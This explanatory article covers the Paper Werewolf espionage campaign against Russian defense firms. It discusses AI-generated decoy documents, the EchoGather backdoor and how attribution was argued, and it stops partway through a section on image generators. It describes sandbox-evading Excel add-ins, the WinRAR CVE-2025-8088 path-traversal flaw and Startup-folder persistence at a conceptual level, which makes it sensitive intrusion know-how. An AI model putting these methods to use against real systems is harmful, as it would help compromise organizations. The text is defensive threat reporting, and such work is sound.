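# The Paper Werewolf campaign: AI-generated decoys sent to Russian defense firms

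## What was reported on 19 December 2025

The Paper Werewolf campaign was a computer-espionage operation aimed at Russian defense and technology companies. It became public on Friday 19 December 2025, when the news agency Reuters and the security company Intezer each published an account of it. The hackers used fake Russian official documents. Reuters mentioned AI in its headline because at least one of these documents appeared to be AI-generated.

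Both accounts are based on the work of Nicole Fishbein, an analyst of malicious software at Intezer. *Tracing a Paper Werewolf campaign through AI-generated decoys and Excel XLLs* (Fishbein, 2025) described the malicious files, the servers behind them and the grounds for blaming a particular group. *Russian defense firms targeted by hackers using AI, other tactics* (Vicens, 2025) reported those findings for Reuters and added comments from Fishbein and from Oleg Shakirov, a researcher on Russian cyber policy. The Russian and Ukrainian embassies in Washington did not respond to Vicens's requests for comment.

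So the technical findings have one origin, and the press coverage is not a second source for them. The Moscow Times' *Pro-Ukrainian Hackers Target Russian Defense Contractors* summarized Reuters, while The Record's *Cyber spies use fake New Year concert invites to target Russian military* relied mainly on Intezer's report. *EchoGather* is the entry for this campaign's malware in Malpedia, a catalogue that the German research organization Fraunhofer runs. It includes a detection rule from September 2026 and still lists Fishbein's report as its only reference.

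Fishbein blamed Paper Werewolf, a group that the Russian security company Kaspersky calls GOFFEE. It has spied almost exclusively on Russian organizations since 2022. Researchers widely believe it is pro-Ukrainian, meaning it acts in Ukraine's interest, whether or not Ukraine directs or pays it.

*Espionage cluster Paper Werewolf engages in destructive behavior*, from BI.ZONE, another Russian security company, uses the more careful word "cluster". Analysts can group intrusions that share tools, servers or habits into one cluster without knowing who carried them out.

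### How the files came to light

Spying of this kind often begins with phishing, a message disguised as something trustworthy so that the reader will open a file or give up a password. The lure is whatever gets the reader to open the file, such as the email or a tempting file name. A decoy is a harmless-looking document that then appears on the screen while malicious software starts unseen.

The software in this campaign was a previously undocumented backdoor, a program that gives an intruder lasting remote access to a computer. Fishbein named it EchoGather. It connects to a control server, a computer the intruders use to send commands for the infected machine to run and to receive files copied from it.

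Fishbein came across the campaign as an outsider, through VirusTotal, a public service for checking suspicious files. Anyone can upload a file, as VirusTotal's *How it works* explains. The service checks submissions with more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklists, and paying customers can search and study the submitted files. A suspicious file uploaded by someone in Russia can therefore soon reach an analyst abroad who has had no contact with that person or their employer.

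The investigation started with an Excel add-in, a small program that adds functions to Excel. Someone in Ukraine uploaded it on 26 October 2025. Three uploads from Russia followed, starting the next day, under a Russian file name that translates as "enemy's planned targets".

One version of the file name had two more words in capitals, НЕ ЗАПУСКАТЬ. Fishbein suggests the full name might mean that the enemy's planned targets should not be released, or that they should not be activated. But *запускать* is also the everyday Russian verb for running a program, so the words may be a warning, "do not run", that a wary employee or a security team added to a file they already knew was malicious. If so, somebody in Russia had spotted the attack before uploading the file. Fishbein does not propose this, and a file name is weak evidence for it.

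Starting from the add-in, Fishbein looked for related files. EchoGather contains the address of its control server, and the hackers had made that address look like a food-delivery site's by using Russian words for delivery, snacks, sushi and discounts. Fishbein searched VirusTotal for files connected with the same domain (the registered name under which a server can be found) and found seven. Two were scripts, short plain-text programs, that contained the backdoor and a fake concert invitation. Fishbein also found a second domain, ruzede, and files connected with it led to a fake letter from a ministry.

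Recon's *Paper Werewolf's Toolbox* (2026), the abstract of a later conference talk on the campaign, describes how Intezer compared historical records of domains and servers to find connections with the group's past activity. To speed this up, its researchers wrote a small program with Claude Code, an AI programming tool from Anthropic.

The records that Fishbein published give this sequence:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
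|---|---|
| 21 May | The ruzede domain first appears in domain records |
| 12 September | Someone registers the food-delivery domain |
| 26 October | Someone in Ukraine uploads the Excel add-in to VirusTotal |
| From 27 October | Three uploads of the add-in follow from Russia |
| 26–27 November | Both domains switch to server addresses in Russia |
| 19 December | Intezer and Reuters publish |

These dates give only a rough idea of when the campaign took place. A domain record shows that a name pointed to a server on a given day, not that an attack was under way. The infrastructure can therefore be traced back to May, but the campaign perhaps began later. Vicens placed the attacks "in recent weeks". By the day of publication, the first upload was almost eight weeks old, and the older domain had existed for nearly seven months.

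Until late November, both domains pointed to Cloudflare, a company whose network sits between a website and its visitors and hides the site's real address. They then switched to addresses in Russia, according to services that estimate where a server is. This does not mean the hackers were in Russia, since people can rent servers almost anywhere. But the switch is a sign that somebody was still maintaining the domains a month after the uploads.

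Fishbein gives no upload dates for the files that contained the two documents. The Record interpreted the concert as a New Year event, which would fit a mailing in autumn or early winter. But the published findings do not show when the hackers made or sent either document.

### The invitation and the letter

The first document is a Russian-language PDF made to look like an invitation to a concert for high-ranking officers. Fishbein called it AI-generated because of faults in its emblem and language. Vicens wrote that it was "apparently" AI-generated.

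The second decoy is a three-page PDF written in the name of the Ministry of Industry and Trade, which oversees Russian manufacturing. In it, a deputy of the ministry supposedly asks companies for documents to justify their prices under the state defense order, the system of government contracts through which Russia buys military equipment. Much of the letter is about missed deadlines and how companies report the approval of their prices. The subject is dull but well chosen, because a company that depends on these contracts has to take questions about their pricing seriously, and the employees who would handle the reply probably work closely with contracts and production figures.

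Fishbein's title uses the plural "AI-generated decoys", but the December report points to signs of AI only in the invitation. The ministry letter matters instead because it has names on it.

### The companies on the letter

The top right of the letter's first page lists three large Russian enterprises, Almaz-Antey, Shvabe and the United Instrument-Making Corporation, each with an email address.

Almaz-Antey is a state-owned company under British sanctions. According to the sanctions entry, reproduced in Firmas.lv's *Almaz-Antey Air and Space Defense Corporation*, it makes anti-aircraft weapons, including surface-to-air missiles, for the Russian army.

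Shvabe makes optical and laser systems and belongs to Rostec, a state corporation that manages more than 800 companies and other entities. When the United States sanctioned Shvabe in June 2022, the U.S. Treasury (2022) described it as the core of Russia's optical industry, with several dozen factories and research centers. The Treasury listed optoelectronic and laser systems for the armed forces among Shvabe's products. (Optoelectronic devices turn light into electrical signals or the reverse, as a night sight does.)

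The United Instrument-Making Corporation is more a head company than a manufacturer. Ruselectronics' *About us* lists it as the head of the Ruselectronics holding, with which it merged in 2017. The holding is part of Rostec and includes more than 140 industrial organizations and research institutes. They make, among other things, airborne and ground radars, military command systems and equipment for electronic warfare, which means jamming or deceiving an enemy's radio and radar. According to the U.S. Treasury, Ruselectronics accounted for more than half of Russia's output of electronic components in 2022.

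The only published link between the three companies and the campaign is the address block of a forged letter. Fishbein wrote that they "might be the intended recipients". The companies are obvious targets for anyone who wants to know what the Russian armed forces are getting and from whom.

The claim about the targets became firmer as news outlets repeated it. According to The Record, Intezer said the companies were "likely the intended targets". Vicens, who described the companies by their line of work but did not name them, wrote that the campaign "targeted several Russian companies", citing the decoy documents. The Moscow Times then put the claim in a headline without mentioning the documents.

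The inference is reasonable, since someone who forges a ministry letter addressed to three real companies most likely means to send it to them. But the address block is part of the forgery and is there to make the letter look real. A circular addressed to three industry giants would look just as convincing to one of their many subsidiaries or suppliers, and the hackers may have copied the whole block from a genuine letter. There is even less evidence of who was meant to receive the concert invitation. Fishbein identifies no addressee, and only the kind of concert suggests that the invitation was aimed at military readers.

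### No known victims

Nobody has publicly identified a computer that the campaign infected. Fishbein does not describe a break-in or a stolen file at any of the three companies, and The Record said it was unclear how successful the attacks were or what information the hackers wanted.

The uploads to VirusTotal do not show whether EchoGather ran on any target's computer. An uploader may have opened the file first, with EchoGather already running. It is just as possible that a mail filter caught the file and a technician submitted it. The uploader may also have been another researcher, or one of the hackers checking whether scanners would detect it. The country of an upload does not help distinguish these possibilities, and the earliest upload came from Ukraine, where none of the supposed targets is located.

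Evidence from the inside, such as a company's network logs or the contents of the control server, would settle the matter. Intezer reported having neither. It had files that other people had uploaded and the public traces of the servers. Fishbein could establish from EchoGather's code what it is able to do, down to the individual commands, but not whether an operator ever gave one of those commands on a machine at Almaz-Antey. Foreign researchers often face this problem with Russian targets. Fishbein told Vicens that such attacks are not necessarily rare, but that outsiders seldom get to examine one because "visibility into them is limited".

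The AI tool is also unknown. Fishbein mentioned "accessible AI tools" to Vicens but named none, so nothing public shows which company's model produced the invitation or whether the hackers paid for it.

*The other side of the front*, the abstract of Fishbein's talk of 14 October 2026, offers new indicators (traces such as file fingerprints and server addresses that defenders can search for) but still mentions no organization that the hackers got into.

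There is evidence from another case that the group can break into company networks. Antipov (2026), in *Заражение до первого включения* ("Infection before the first start-up"), reports that the Russian security company F6 found Paper Werewolf deep inside a Russian company's network, where it had planted backdoors in the files the company used to install Windows on new machines. That intrusion also began with phishing emails and decoy documents. Antipov does not connect it with EchoGather's appearance in October 2025 or with the three companies on the letter.

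## How the attack worked and where the fake documents came in

The files Fishbein collected form three delivery routes, all of which end with EchoGather running on a Windows computer. One starts with the Excel add-in. Another uses a script that displays the concert invitation. The third starts with an archive (a single file that contains others, usually compressed) and leads to the letter from the ministry.

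### The Excel add-in

Add-ins of this kind are libraries of compiled code with file names ending in .xll. Companies write them to add functions that Excel lacks, such as an in-house pricing formula. Double-clicking the file starts Excel, which loads the library and runs its code as if it were Excel's own.

Attackers used to rely more on macros, scripts that automate work in a spreadsheet. Excel runs macros through a separate engine with built-in safeguards. It blocks macros in files from the internet, can require a digital signature and shows several warnings. An add-in bypasses that engine and its checks. Its code runs inside Excel with the powers of an ordinary program, so it can call any Windows function or start other software. Fishbein thinks this may be why some attackers prefer add-ins.

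Hackers were also looking for substitutes for macros after Microsoft decided in the summer of 2022 to block those from the internet, and add-ins became a popular one, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Excel has made an important security move*. But the shift had begun earlier. Fishbein dates the first documented malicious add-in of this type to 2017, when the espionage group APT10 used it, and its spread among ordinary criminals to 2021. The method was about eight years old by October 2025, though it was new for Paper Werewolf.

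Most malicious add-ins act as soon as Excel loads them, but this one waited until Excel had finished one of its background tasks. Security products often test a suspicious file by running it briefly in a sandbox, an isolated environment that imitates a real computer, and a file that does nothing during the test may pass. After the wait, the add-in saved EchoGather to the disk and started it without a visible window.

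The Record wrote that the add-in downloaded the backdoor, but according to Fishbein's analysis, the add-in already contained it. In that case, a company that inspects downloads would have had no second file to catch.

Fishbein describes no decoy in this route. Somebody who opened "enemy's planned targets" would have seen Excel start and, presumably, no targets.

### The script and the concert invitation

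The invitation was stored in two identical scripts for PowerShell, a tool built into Windows for automating administrative work. Each script contains the invitation and the EchoGather backdoor, both stored as text. When the script runs, it unpacks both files, opens the invitation on the screen and starts the backdoor in the background.

How the script was delivered is unknown. It probably came with something else that started it, because Windows by default opens a PowerShell script in a text editor when a user double-clicks it. The ministry letter came from a very similar script that arrived in an archive. Given that resemblance, the invitation's script may also have arrived in an archive, one that nobody has found or published.

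### The WinRAR archive and the ministry letter

The archive in this campaign exploited a flaw in WinRAR, a widely used Windows program for packing and unpacking archives. The Slovak security company ESET discovered the flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-8088, in July 2025, when another group was already exploiting it.

The flaw involved two ordinary features of Windows. The first is the alternate data stream, which is extra data attached to a file under a separate label. Windows does not normally show these streams, so a file can look small and harmless and still have a program attached. The second is that a file's name can include its location, which can contain instructions to go up one or more folders and then into a different part of the disk. An unpacking program is supposed to block such instructions and put everything in the folder the user chose.

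Vulnerable versions of WinRAR did not block file paths that led outside the extraction folder when those paths were in an alternate data stream. An archive could therefore appear to contain one harmless file while WinRAR wrote a hidden one elsewhere. The Startup folder is the most useful location for an attacker because Windows runs its contents each time the user logs in, so no suspicious program has to run when the user opens the archive.

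In the July attacks that ESET studied, WinRAR showed users a list of error messages about locations that did not exist. ESET suspects that the attackers added junk entries to push the lines that could reveal the attack down the list, where users would see them only by scrolling.

In the Paper Werewolf campaign, the sequence went like this:

1. The target opened the archive with an old version of WinRAR.
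2. WinRAR placed a short hidden script in the Startup folder.
3. At the next login, Windows ran that script, which downloaded a second one.
4. The second script opened the ministry letter and started EchoGather behind it.

Fishbein's December report mentions the Startup folder as an example of where such files can land. In the abstract of the October 2026 talk, Fishbein says the script in this campaign went there.

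If so, the letter was poor camouflage. The target would have opened an archive, perhaps found nothing worth reading in it, and then seen a letter from the ministry after logging in the next morning. Windows also runs the contents of the Startup folder at every login, so unless the script deleted itself, which Fishbein does not mention, the letter would have kept reappearing for as long as the second script was available to download.

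### What EchoGather does

EchoGather first collects the computer's name and network addresses, the user's name, the company network the computer belongs to, and a few technical details about itself. It sends these to the control server, then sends them again after each random pause of 300 to 360 seconds. A computer that stays on sends 240 to 288 reports a day. The pauses are probably random because contact at exact intervals is easier to spot in a network's records.

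EchoGather sends these reports as ordinary web traffic. It can work through a proxy, a server that many companies route their employees' browsing through. It also ignores errors in the security certificates that normally prove a site's identity. Both features suit a program meant for office networks, where a proxy may replace those certificates with its own to inspect the traffic.

The hackers can give EchoGather four commands:

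- run a command on the computer and return the result
- send back the backdoor's own settings
- copy a file from the computer to the control server
- write a file from the control server onto the computer

Large files leave in pieces of 512 kilobytes, so a ten-megabyte technical drawing would take twenty.

Fishbein called the backdoor "new, yet simple". None of its four commands records keystrokes, takes screenshots or searches the disk for interesting documents, so an operator has to look around with typed commands and choose what to take. But because the backdoor can write files, the operator can make up for much of this by sending over a more specialized program and running it. According to the Recon abstract, the design suits a long stay in a network better than a quick theft.

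BI.ZONE's *Tinker Tailor Soldier*, which covers attacks in March and April 2026, also describes EchoGather. BI.ZONE found the backdoor "largely unchanged": it still collects details of the machine, runs commands and transfers files in both directions. Intezer is therefore no longer the only source for what the backdoor does, though it is still the only source for the account of the 2025 campaign.

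### The documents came after the click

In both routes that used a document, a malicious script was already running when the document opened. The target had let the hackers in earlier by opening something else, so any doubts about the invitation or its emblem would have come too late to keep them out.

Press accounts differ on the role of the fake documents. Vicens called them decoys, which matches the sequence in the files. The Record called them lures that the hackers used "to entice victims". That would be true if the target saw the invitation in an email and then clicked on something, but the published files contain no such step.

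Paper Werewolf has used documents as lures. In the spring 2026 attacks, BI.ZONE found emails with an attached PDF that had to persuade the reader to click a button for installing an update. Clicking it downloaded an archive with a fake Adobe installer, which started EchoGather when run. BI.ZONE's *Paper Werewolf targets Russia with WinRAR zero‑day vulnerability* describes an attack of 22 July 2025 in which opening a supposed request from the same ministry inside an archive was enough to set off the attack. (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix exists.) The target had to judge that document by its name, but its contents didn't have to persuade them to do anything more.

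The 2025 invitation and letter served to keep victims from becoming suspicious. A person who sees a tedious letter about pricing will probably close it and carry on, but if nothing appeared, they might wonder why, try again or call the IT department. BI.ZONE gives the same purpose for a decoy in another of the group's attacks, an application form for flight training that opened "to distract a victim".

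EchoGather needs time to work, so the hackers benefit if the decoy doesn't make the victim suspicious. An officer who noticed the strange bird on the invitation might report it and cut that time short. A convincing document might also lead the victim to forward the original archive to a colleague, who could then open it too, though there is no evidence that this happened. As far as the files show, the quality of the documents could affect how long the hackers stayed undetected, but not whether they got in to begin with.

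### The missing emails and the file names

Some kind of message probably had to do that. Intezer published no emails from the campaign, and Vicens describes none. Even the assumption that the files came by email is based on the group's usual practice.

BI.ZONE described an example from early July 2025, when the hackers posed as a representative of a Russian research institute passing on a letter from a ministry. They sent the email from the hacked account of a real furniture supplier, so it came from an address with a genuine history. A hidden one-pixel image let them see whether the recipient had opened it. Much of the deception was in the sender and the story, which the recipient saw before reaching any document. If the hackers in the later campaign used AI to write something persuasive, it was most likely in a message like this, but none from that campaign has surfaced.

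What survives of the approach is the names of the files. A target could read those before deciding what to do.

The add-in's name, Плановые цели противника ("enemy's planned targets"), suggests information that somebody in the armed forces or at a weapons company would badly want to see. But because the enemy is unnamed, a Russian-speaking reader in Ukraine could find it just as tempting. The name alone is therefore weak evidence of which side the hackers meant to reach.

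The archive was named Вх.письмо_Мипромторг. The first part is a standard office abbreviation for "incoming letter", and the rest is a short form of the ministry's name, *Минпромторг*, with the "н" missing. The recipient of a letter marks it "incoming", so the name would suit a story like the one from early July, in which an intermediary forwards a letter that has already arrived somewhere else. That is an inference from one abbreviation, and a careless forger could have picked it without any story in mind.

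The missing letter in the name could have hurt the attack more than anything in the decoys, because the target could see it before clicking, when suspicion could still have stopped the attack. The faults in the invitation became visible only after the click. The hackers could spell the name, or at least copy it, since it is correct in the archive from 22 July.

One version of the add-in's name ends in НЕ ЗАПУСКАТЬ. Fishbein reads these words as part of the phrase about targets, but they may instead be somebody's warning, "do not run".

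The wording better supports reading the phrase as a warning. Russian signs often state a prohibition with "не" and a bare infinitive, as in НЕ ВКЛЮЧАТЬ ("do not switch on") on a switch under repair. The verb fits awkwardly with "the enemy's planned targets", and the capitals separate the two words from the rest of the name, as you would expect if they were added later.

The technical record also supports this. Fishbein lists a single fingerprint for the add-in, a value calculated from the file's contents that doesn't change when the file is renamed. So the two names apparently belong to copies of the same file, with the warning added to the name of one copy. It would be strange for the hackers to add that warning, because they needed the target to run the file.

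The name could still mean that the targets must not be released, as Fishbein suggests. Such a note can make a file look secret and more tempting to open, and the hackers could have sent the same file under two names. The warning is the more likely explanation, but it is an inference that only the person who uploaded the file could confirm.

### What blocks these routes

Updating WinRAR prevents the archive attack. Version 7.13, released on 30 July 2025, stops archives from placing files outside the folder the user selected, according to TechSpot's *Security flaw in WinRAR allows malware to install at Windows startup*. The flaw affects WinRAR for Windows up to version 7.12. If the hackers sent the ministry archive in the autumn, it could work only against people who had not installed the update.

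Many people probably had not updated WinRAR, which has more than 500 million users, according to Help Net Security's *WinRAR zero-day was exploited by two threat actors (CVE-2025-8088)* (2025), and does not update itself. On 12 August 2025, the US government added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to exploit and set a deadline of 2 September for dealing with it, according to the entry in GCVE's *Path traversal vulnerability in WinRAR* (2025). Hackers were still using the flaw in June 2026, according to Constantin's *Two Russian APT groups are exploiting a WinRAR flaw* (2026).

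Version 7.13 is now only a minimum. Malwarebytes' *WinRAR flaw could allow attackers to take control of your computer* (2026) reports that WinRAR 7.23 fixes a newer flaw that could also let an attacker run code, and that users still have to install it by hand. A test version from September 2026 makes alternate data streams a little easier to notice, because the command-line program now lists the names of the streams it handles instead of processing them silently, according to its release notes (WinRAR, 2026).

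Microsoft has restricted add-ins from the internet since 2023, when it announced that Excel users would no longer be able to enable them with a single click (Alemayehu, 2023). The block is now the default in Excel for Microsoft 365 and in the 2016, 2019, 2021 and 2024 editions, according to Microsoft's *Excel is blocking untrusted XLL add-ins by default*. Up-to-date copies of these editions should therefore have blocked the file when it appeared in October 2025.

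A user can get around the block by ticking a box in the file's properties, and a company can do so by marking a folder or website as trusted. Excel also relies on a label that Windows attaches to downloaded files, and a file that arrives another way, such as on a USB stick, may not have one. (The label is an alternate data stream, the same feature that the WinRAR attackers abused.) Microsoft's advice includes a test that works without the label. Nobody needs an add-in just to read a workbook, so there is no reason for a list of targets to be one.

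Nobody knows what launched the script with the invitation, so the evidence doesn't point to a specific fix for it. Security software may recognize EchoGather, and a company that watches its network may notice the malware's regular reports to an unfamiliar server. BI.ZONE recommends monitoring around the clock because the group still uses many techniques that are easy to detect. BI.ZONE sells security services, but its advice also fits what came next. The fake Adobe installer of spring 2026 only needed a user willing to run it, without an Excel add-in or a flaw in WinRAR.

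## What the incident is said to show

In the same Reuters article, Nicole Fishbein and Oleg Shakirov drew different lessons from the findings. Russian security companies, which had been tracking the group for years, give a third account of it, in which AI plays little part.

### AI lowers the barrier

Fishbein told Vicens the fake documents show that "accessible AI tools can be repurposed for malicious goals" and that new technologies can "lower the barrier for sophisticated attacks". The core problem, in Fishbein's view, is misuse rather than the technology itself. Fishbein's December report is technical and draws no general lesson about AI.

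A lower barrier means that an attack takes less skill, time or money than before. Forging an invitation to a Russian officers' concert takes good formal Russian, an idea of what such invitations look like and some skill at layout. People who can write a backdoor don't necessarily have any of these. A general-purpose AI tool offers all three, perhaps badly, but a decoy that appears after the backdoor has started doesn't have to be good. The faulty emblem doesn't undermine Fishbein's point and may even support it, since the hackers used the invitation anyway.

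The remark about misuse is a judgment about responsibility, which analysis of the files cannot settle. The same tool could write a genuine invitation, and a request for one would not reveal the backdoor to the tool's maker. That is a fair reason to blame the hackers, but someone could accept every finding in the report and still think that AI companies should do more to prevent such uses.

"Sophisticated" is the awkward word in Fishbein's comment. The apparent AI work, the invitation, was the least sophisticated part of the attack.

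### Ordinary wartime spying

Shakirov told Vicens there was "nothing unusual" about pro-Ukrainian hackers spying on Russian defense companies during the war. Access to these contractors could reveal how Russia makes everything from gun sights to air-defense systems, who supplies the parts and what is in development. An enemy would want this information even without AI to help get it.

Other groups sought similar information. BI.ZONE's *Core Werewolf bolsters attacks against Russia's defense industry and critical infrastructure* (2024) describes one that had been attacking Russian defense enterprises since at least August 2021, half a year before the full-scale invasion. BI.ZONE's *Mysterious Werewolf hits defense industry with new RingSpy backdoor* describes another, which also used a WinRAR flaw and decoy PDFs. The Russian security company Positive Technologies told the state news agency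 TASS that 57 hacker groups were active against Russia in 2025. These reports support the view that such attacks are common, but don't establish that the attackers were pro-Ukrainian.

Shakirov thought the choice of targets might be new, because Paper Werewolf may have expanded from government agencies, energy, finance and telecoms into other sectors. Two earlier lists of victims fit this, since neither mentions defense. In December 2024 BI.ZONE named government, energy, financial and media organizations, among others. Kaspersky found targets in media and telecommunications, construction, government and energy in the second half of 2024.

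The change may have begun before the campaign that Fishbein found. One of the group's targets in July 2025 was a Russian manufacturer of specialized equipment, according to BI.ZONE's *Paper Werewolf cyber spies exploit WinRAR vulnerabilities* (2025). There may also have been no change. The abstract of Fishbein's October 2026 talk describes operations against the defense industry since 2022, but gives no early examples. A defense company that found spies in its network might also prefer not to appear on a public list of victims. The evidence supports little more than Shakirov's "may," especially since the targets in this campaign are themselves inferred.

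Shakirov's published comments don't mention AI, so they are not a reply to Fishbein. The campaign could have been ordinary spying with a new tool.

Vicens also concluded that the hack suggests how "aggressively" Ukraine and its allies are seeking a military advantage. This assumes the hackers act for Ukraine or an ally, but in the same article Fishbein called it an open question whether they were working with any state.

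### A capable group

The Russian companies' reports cover other attacks by the group, before and after the one Fishbein found. In August 2025, after Paper Werewolf exploited the WinRAR zero-day, BI.ZONE said the group had "strong capabilities in bypassing defenses". In its report on spring 2026, BI.ZONE said the malware the group writes for itself showed "a high level of expertise and technical maturity". Positive Technologies found that the group could stay hidden for long periods "even in well protected environments", and that its attacks had forced several Russian companies to halt operations temporarily. Kaspersky did not rate the group's skill, but said the group keeps refining its tools and adding new ones.

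On this evidence, the group is dangerous because of what it can do once it is inside a network, and the invitation is only a way to get in. BI.ZONE's long report on the 2026 attacks mentions AI once, to suggest that the hackers may have used it to write one small loader, a program that starts other malware.

Some of this capability may come from other people's work. Shortly before the zero-day attacks, someone offered a WinRAR exploit for $80,000 on an underground forum. BI.ZONE thinks Paper Werewolf may have bought it, which would take money more than skill. In *Fortune-Telling on Goffee Grouds*, the full report from Positive Technologies, Galkin and Koloskova found that the group had built many of its custom tools from open-source projects, though competent programmers do that too.

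Intezer was much less impressed in December 2025. Fishbein saw "clear gaps in both technical execution and linguistic accuracy" and concluded that the group's tradecraft was "still developing". By contrast, the abstract of Intezer's 2026 talk at Recon calls the Excel add-in "a clean, mature example" of its kind and the group "a capable actor". Intezer may have learned more about the group in the meantime, although a conference abstract also has to make its subject sound interesting.

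### What each observer can see

The observers looked at different stages of the group's attacks, which explains much of the disagreement. Intezer had files from VirusTotal, mostly ones used at the start of an attack. Galkin and Koloskova drew on investigations inside victims' networks, after several Russian organizations called in Positive Technologies during 2024. They found tools the intruders had installed after getting in and some of the commands the intruders had typed.

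Even with inside access, Galkin and Koloskova could not analyze most of the new tools they saw in 2025, because each would decrypt only in the environment of the machine it was meant for. An analyst who finds such a file on VirusTotal has even less to work with. So the group can look clumsy to outside analysts and skilled to those with inside access, without either being wrong.

Evidence gathered inside companies has its own bias. Companies usually call in investigators after a serious intrusion, so Positive Technologies sees the group's successes. The group's failed attacks, such as an email that a filter caught, are more likely to end up on VirusTotal.

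Kaspersky relies on telemetry, the data its products send back from customers' computers. All the targets it identified in the second half of 2024 were in Russia. That could be because the group attacked nobody else, or because Kaspersky was looking where it has customers. In the summer of 2025, BI.ZONE also found targets in Uzbekistan.

Shakirov had no separate view of the attack, as far as the Reuters article shows, and was commenting on Intezer's findings.

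### What each has to gain

Intezer sells AI products for sorting security alerts, and Fishbein's report carries advertisements for them. Below the report is a link to another Intezer article with the line "AI is lowering the barrier to sophisticated attacks", almost the same words Fishbein used to Reuters. A company that sells AI for defense gains if customers believe attackers are using AI, and also if they blame misuse rather than the technology. These interests don't make Fishbein wrong, and the judgment that the group was still developing is, if anything, poor advertising, because customers buy more when attackers seem frightening.

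The Russian companies also sell protection, and BI.ZONE ends its December 2024 report on the group by recommending its own paid service. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* (2026) reports a 93 percent rise in AI-assisted targeted attacks in 2025. If BI.ZONE had seen Paper Werewolf relying heavily on AI, it would have had good reason to publicize that.

The Russian companies' ties to their government are a more serious concern. CNA (2025), an American research organization, studied Kaspersky, Positive Technologies and Security Code, all of which had record revenues in 2024. According to CNA, the US government and press reports have identified Positive Technologies as a contractor that supports Russian intelligence in offensive operations, and intelligence services recruit hackers at its annual conference. Kaspersky has faced repeated accusations that its antivirus software copied secret files from other countries'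 computers. Kaspersky and Positive Technologies reject the American allegations, according to NDTV.

In *When the Chips Were Down, Russian Cybersecurity Picked a Side*, a Lawfare article on the study, Uren (2025) concluded that the three companies' ties to the state had grown stronger since the invasion. In *Russia's Cyber Firms Are Getting Rich During War*, also on Lawfare, Sherman (2025) wrote that Russian companies talk of "cyber war" to win government contracts, some out of conviction and others for the money.

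BI.ZONE is not one of the three cases in CNA's study, so the study offers no direct evidence about it. But CNA found that the Russian state can coerce any company when it wants to. CTIIC's *Kaspersky Lab Products Expose US Users' Data to Russian Intelligence Collection* (2023) reports that Russian law obliges companies to assist the FSB, Russia's security service. CTIIC is part of US intelligence, so it is not a neutral source.

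A Russian security company therefore has reasons to make an enemy group look formidable and to keep quiet about which weapons factories lost what. It has less reason to misdescribe how the malware works. BI.ZONE publishes file fingerprints that foreign analysts can check, and its account of EchoGather agrees with Fishbein's. The companies' technical findings deserve more trust than their descriptions of how formidable the group is.

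Western companies can face similar pressures. In February 2026, two people told Reuters that executives at the American company Palo Alto Networks had removed a reference to China from a report on a spying campaign because they feared retaliation (Insurance Journal, 2026). Palo Alto called any link to Chinese rules on buying software "speculative and false". Uren thinks that all security companies are patriotic under pressure.

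### Why Western companies publish so little about attacks on Russia

The abstract of the Recon talk calls the lack of research on attacks against Russia a "persistent blind spot" and describes the group's methods as largely undocumented in English. The second claim is too strong. BI.ZONE, Kaspersky and Positive Technologies have all published detailed reports in English, though Western companies have written little.

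The simplest reason is that they have few customers there. Security companies learn much from the computers they protect. iTnews' *Infosec industry splits into political lines in the hunt for spies*, from the mid-2010s, reported that Kaspersky had uncovered American operations partly because it sold products in countries such as Iran and Russia. The American company CrowdStrike refused to sell in Russia or China so that neither government could press it to suppress findings, but this made it less likely to notice attacks on those countries. Sanctions now make it hard to imagine a company like Shvabe hiring an American firm to search its network.

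Western security companies also have little financial reason to report on attacks against Russian firms. *A tale of two cybers* (2020), a study of public threat reports, found that such reports serve as advertising as much as intelligence. Companies investigate only some threats and publish only some of what they find, favoring attacks on prominent victims. The study was about the neglect of civil-society groups, which can't afford expensive protection. A Russian missile maker has money, but Western companies can't easily accept it, and a report on an attack against the missile maker warns none of their customers.

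Some companies also prefer not to expose hackers on their own side. CyberScoop's *In the opaque world of government hacking, private firms grapple with allegiances* reported that the American company FireEye avoided exposing certain operations by "friendlies". The founder of the Dutch company Fox-IT said the company had withheld details of a piece of malware because publishing them might interfere with American and British spying. But Sean Sullivan of the Finnish company F-Secure said his company treated American tools no differently from Russian or Chinese ones.

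Publishing the group's server addresses helps Russian companies block them, so a company that supports Ukraine might well hesitate to do it. There is no evidence that anyone held back research on Paper Werewolf for this reason, and Fishbein did publish the addresses.

Because there are so few Western reports to compare it with, a fairly typical campaign can look like a turning point. Shakirov's remark that it is "nothing unusual" helps correct that impression.

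### Where the readings part

The disagreement comes down to four questions:

1. **Did AI make the fake documents?** If a careless person made the invitation, this campaign no longer supports Fishbein's lesson about AI. Shakirov's point and the Russian companies' picture of the group would be unaffected.
2. **Was Paper Werewolf behind the campaign?** If it wasn't, what the Russian companies know about the group tells us little about this attack.
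3. **Whom does Paper Werewolf work for?** Shakirov assumed that the hackers were pro-Ukrainian. Vicens's remark about Ukraine and its allies needs a closer connection than that.
4. **Did AI make the hackers more dangerous?** Fishbein's comments suggest that it did. The Russian companies' reports describe a group that was already dangerous, and it may have gained very little from a machine-made concert invitation.

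## Were the fake documents made by AI?

An AI image generator very probably produced the concert invitation. Nobody has published comparable evidence that AI wrote the letter from the Ministry of Industry and Trade, and a person could have written all of it.

### The faults in the invitation

Fishbein published a picture of the invitation and pointed out four faults. One is in the lower right corner, where a stamp should show Russia's coat of arms. The real emblem is a two-headed eagle under three crowns, holding a scepter and an orb. Fishbein found a distorted figure on the stamp instead, which looks more like some kind of bird.

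In several places the invitation has Д, the Russian D, where Л, the Russian L, belongs. Д looks like Л with a line and two small feet added at the bottom, so someone who doesn't read Russian could confuse them, but to a Russian reader they are as different as D and L.

The other lettering error is *праздиика*, which should be *праздника*, a form of the word for "holiday" or "celebration". It has и in place of н. Both letters have two upright strokes, joined by a slanting line in и and a level one in н. A similar error in English would be "ceiebration" for "celebration".

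The fourth fault is the phrase *с глубоким уважением приглашает*, "with deep respect invites". The grammar is correct, but Russians normally write "with deep respect" above the signature in a letter. Fishbein calls the phrase unnatural for a formal invitation.

The phrase is the weakest evidence of AI, because anyone who doesn't know formal Russian well might write it. The badly drawn eagle is much harder to explain as a human mistake, because a forger can copy the coat of arms from a government website in a few seconds and has little reason to draw it.

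### Why image generators misspell

Many image generators are diffusion models. Developers add random noise to pictures and train these models to remove it. To make a new picture, a model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's request, until an image is left.

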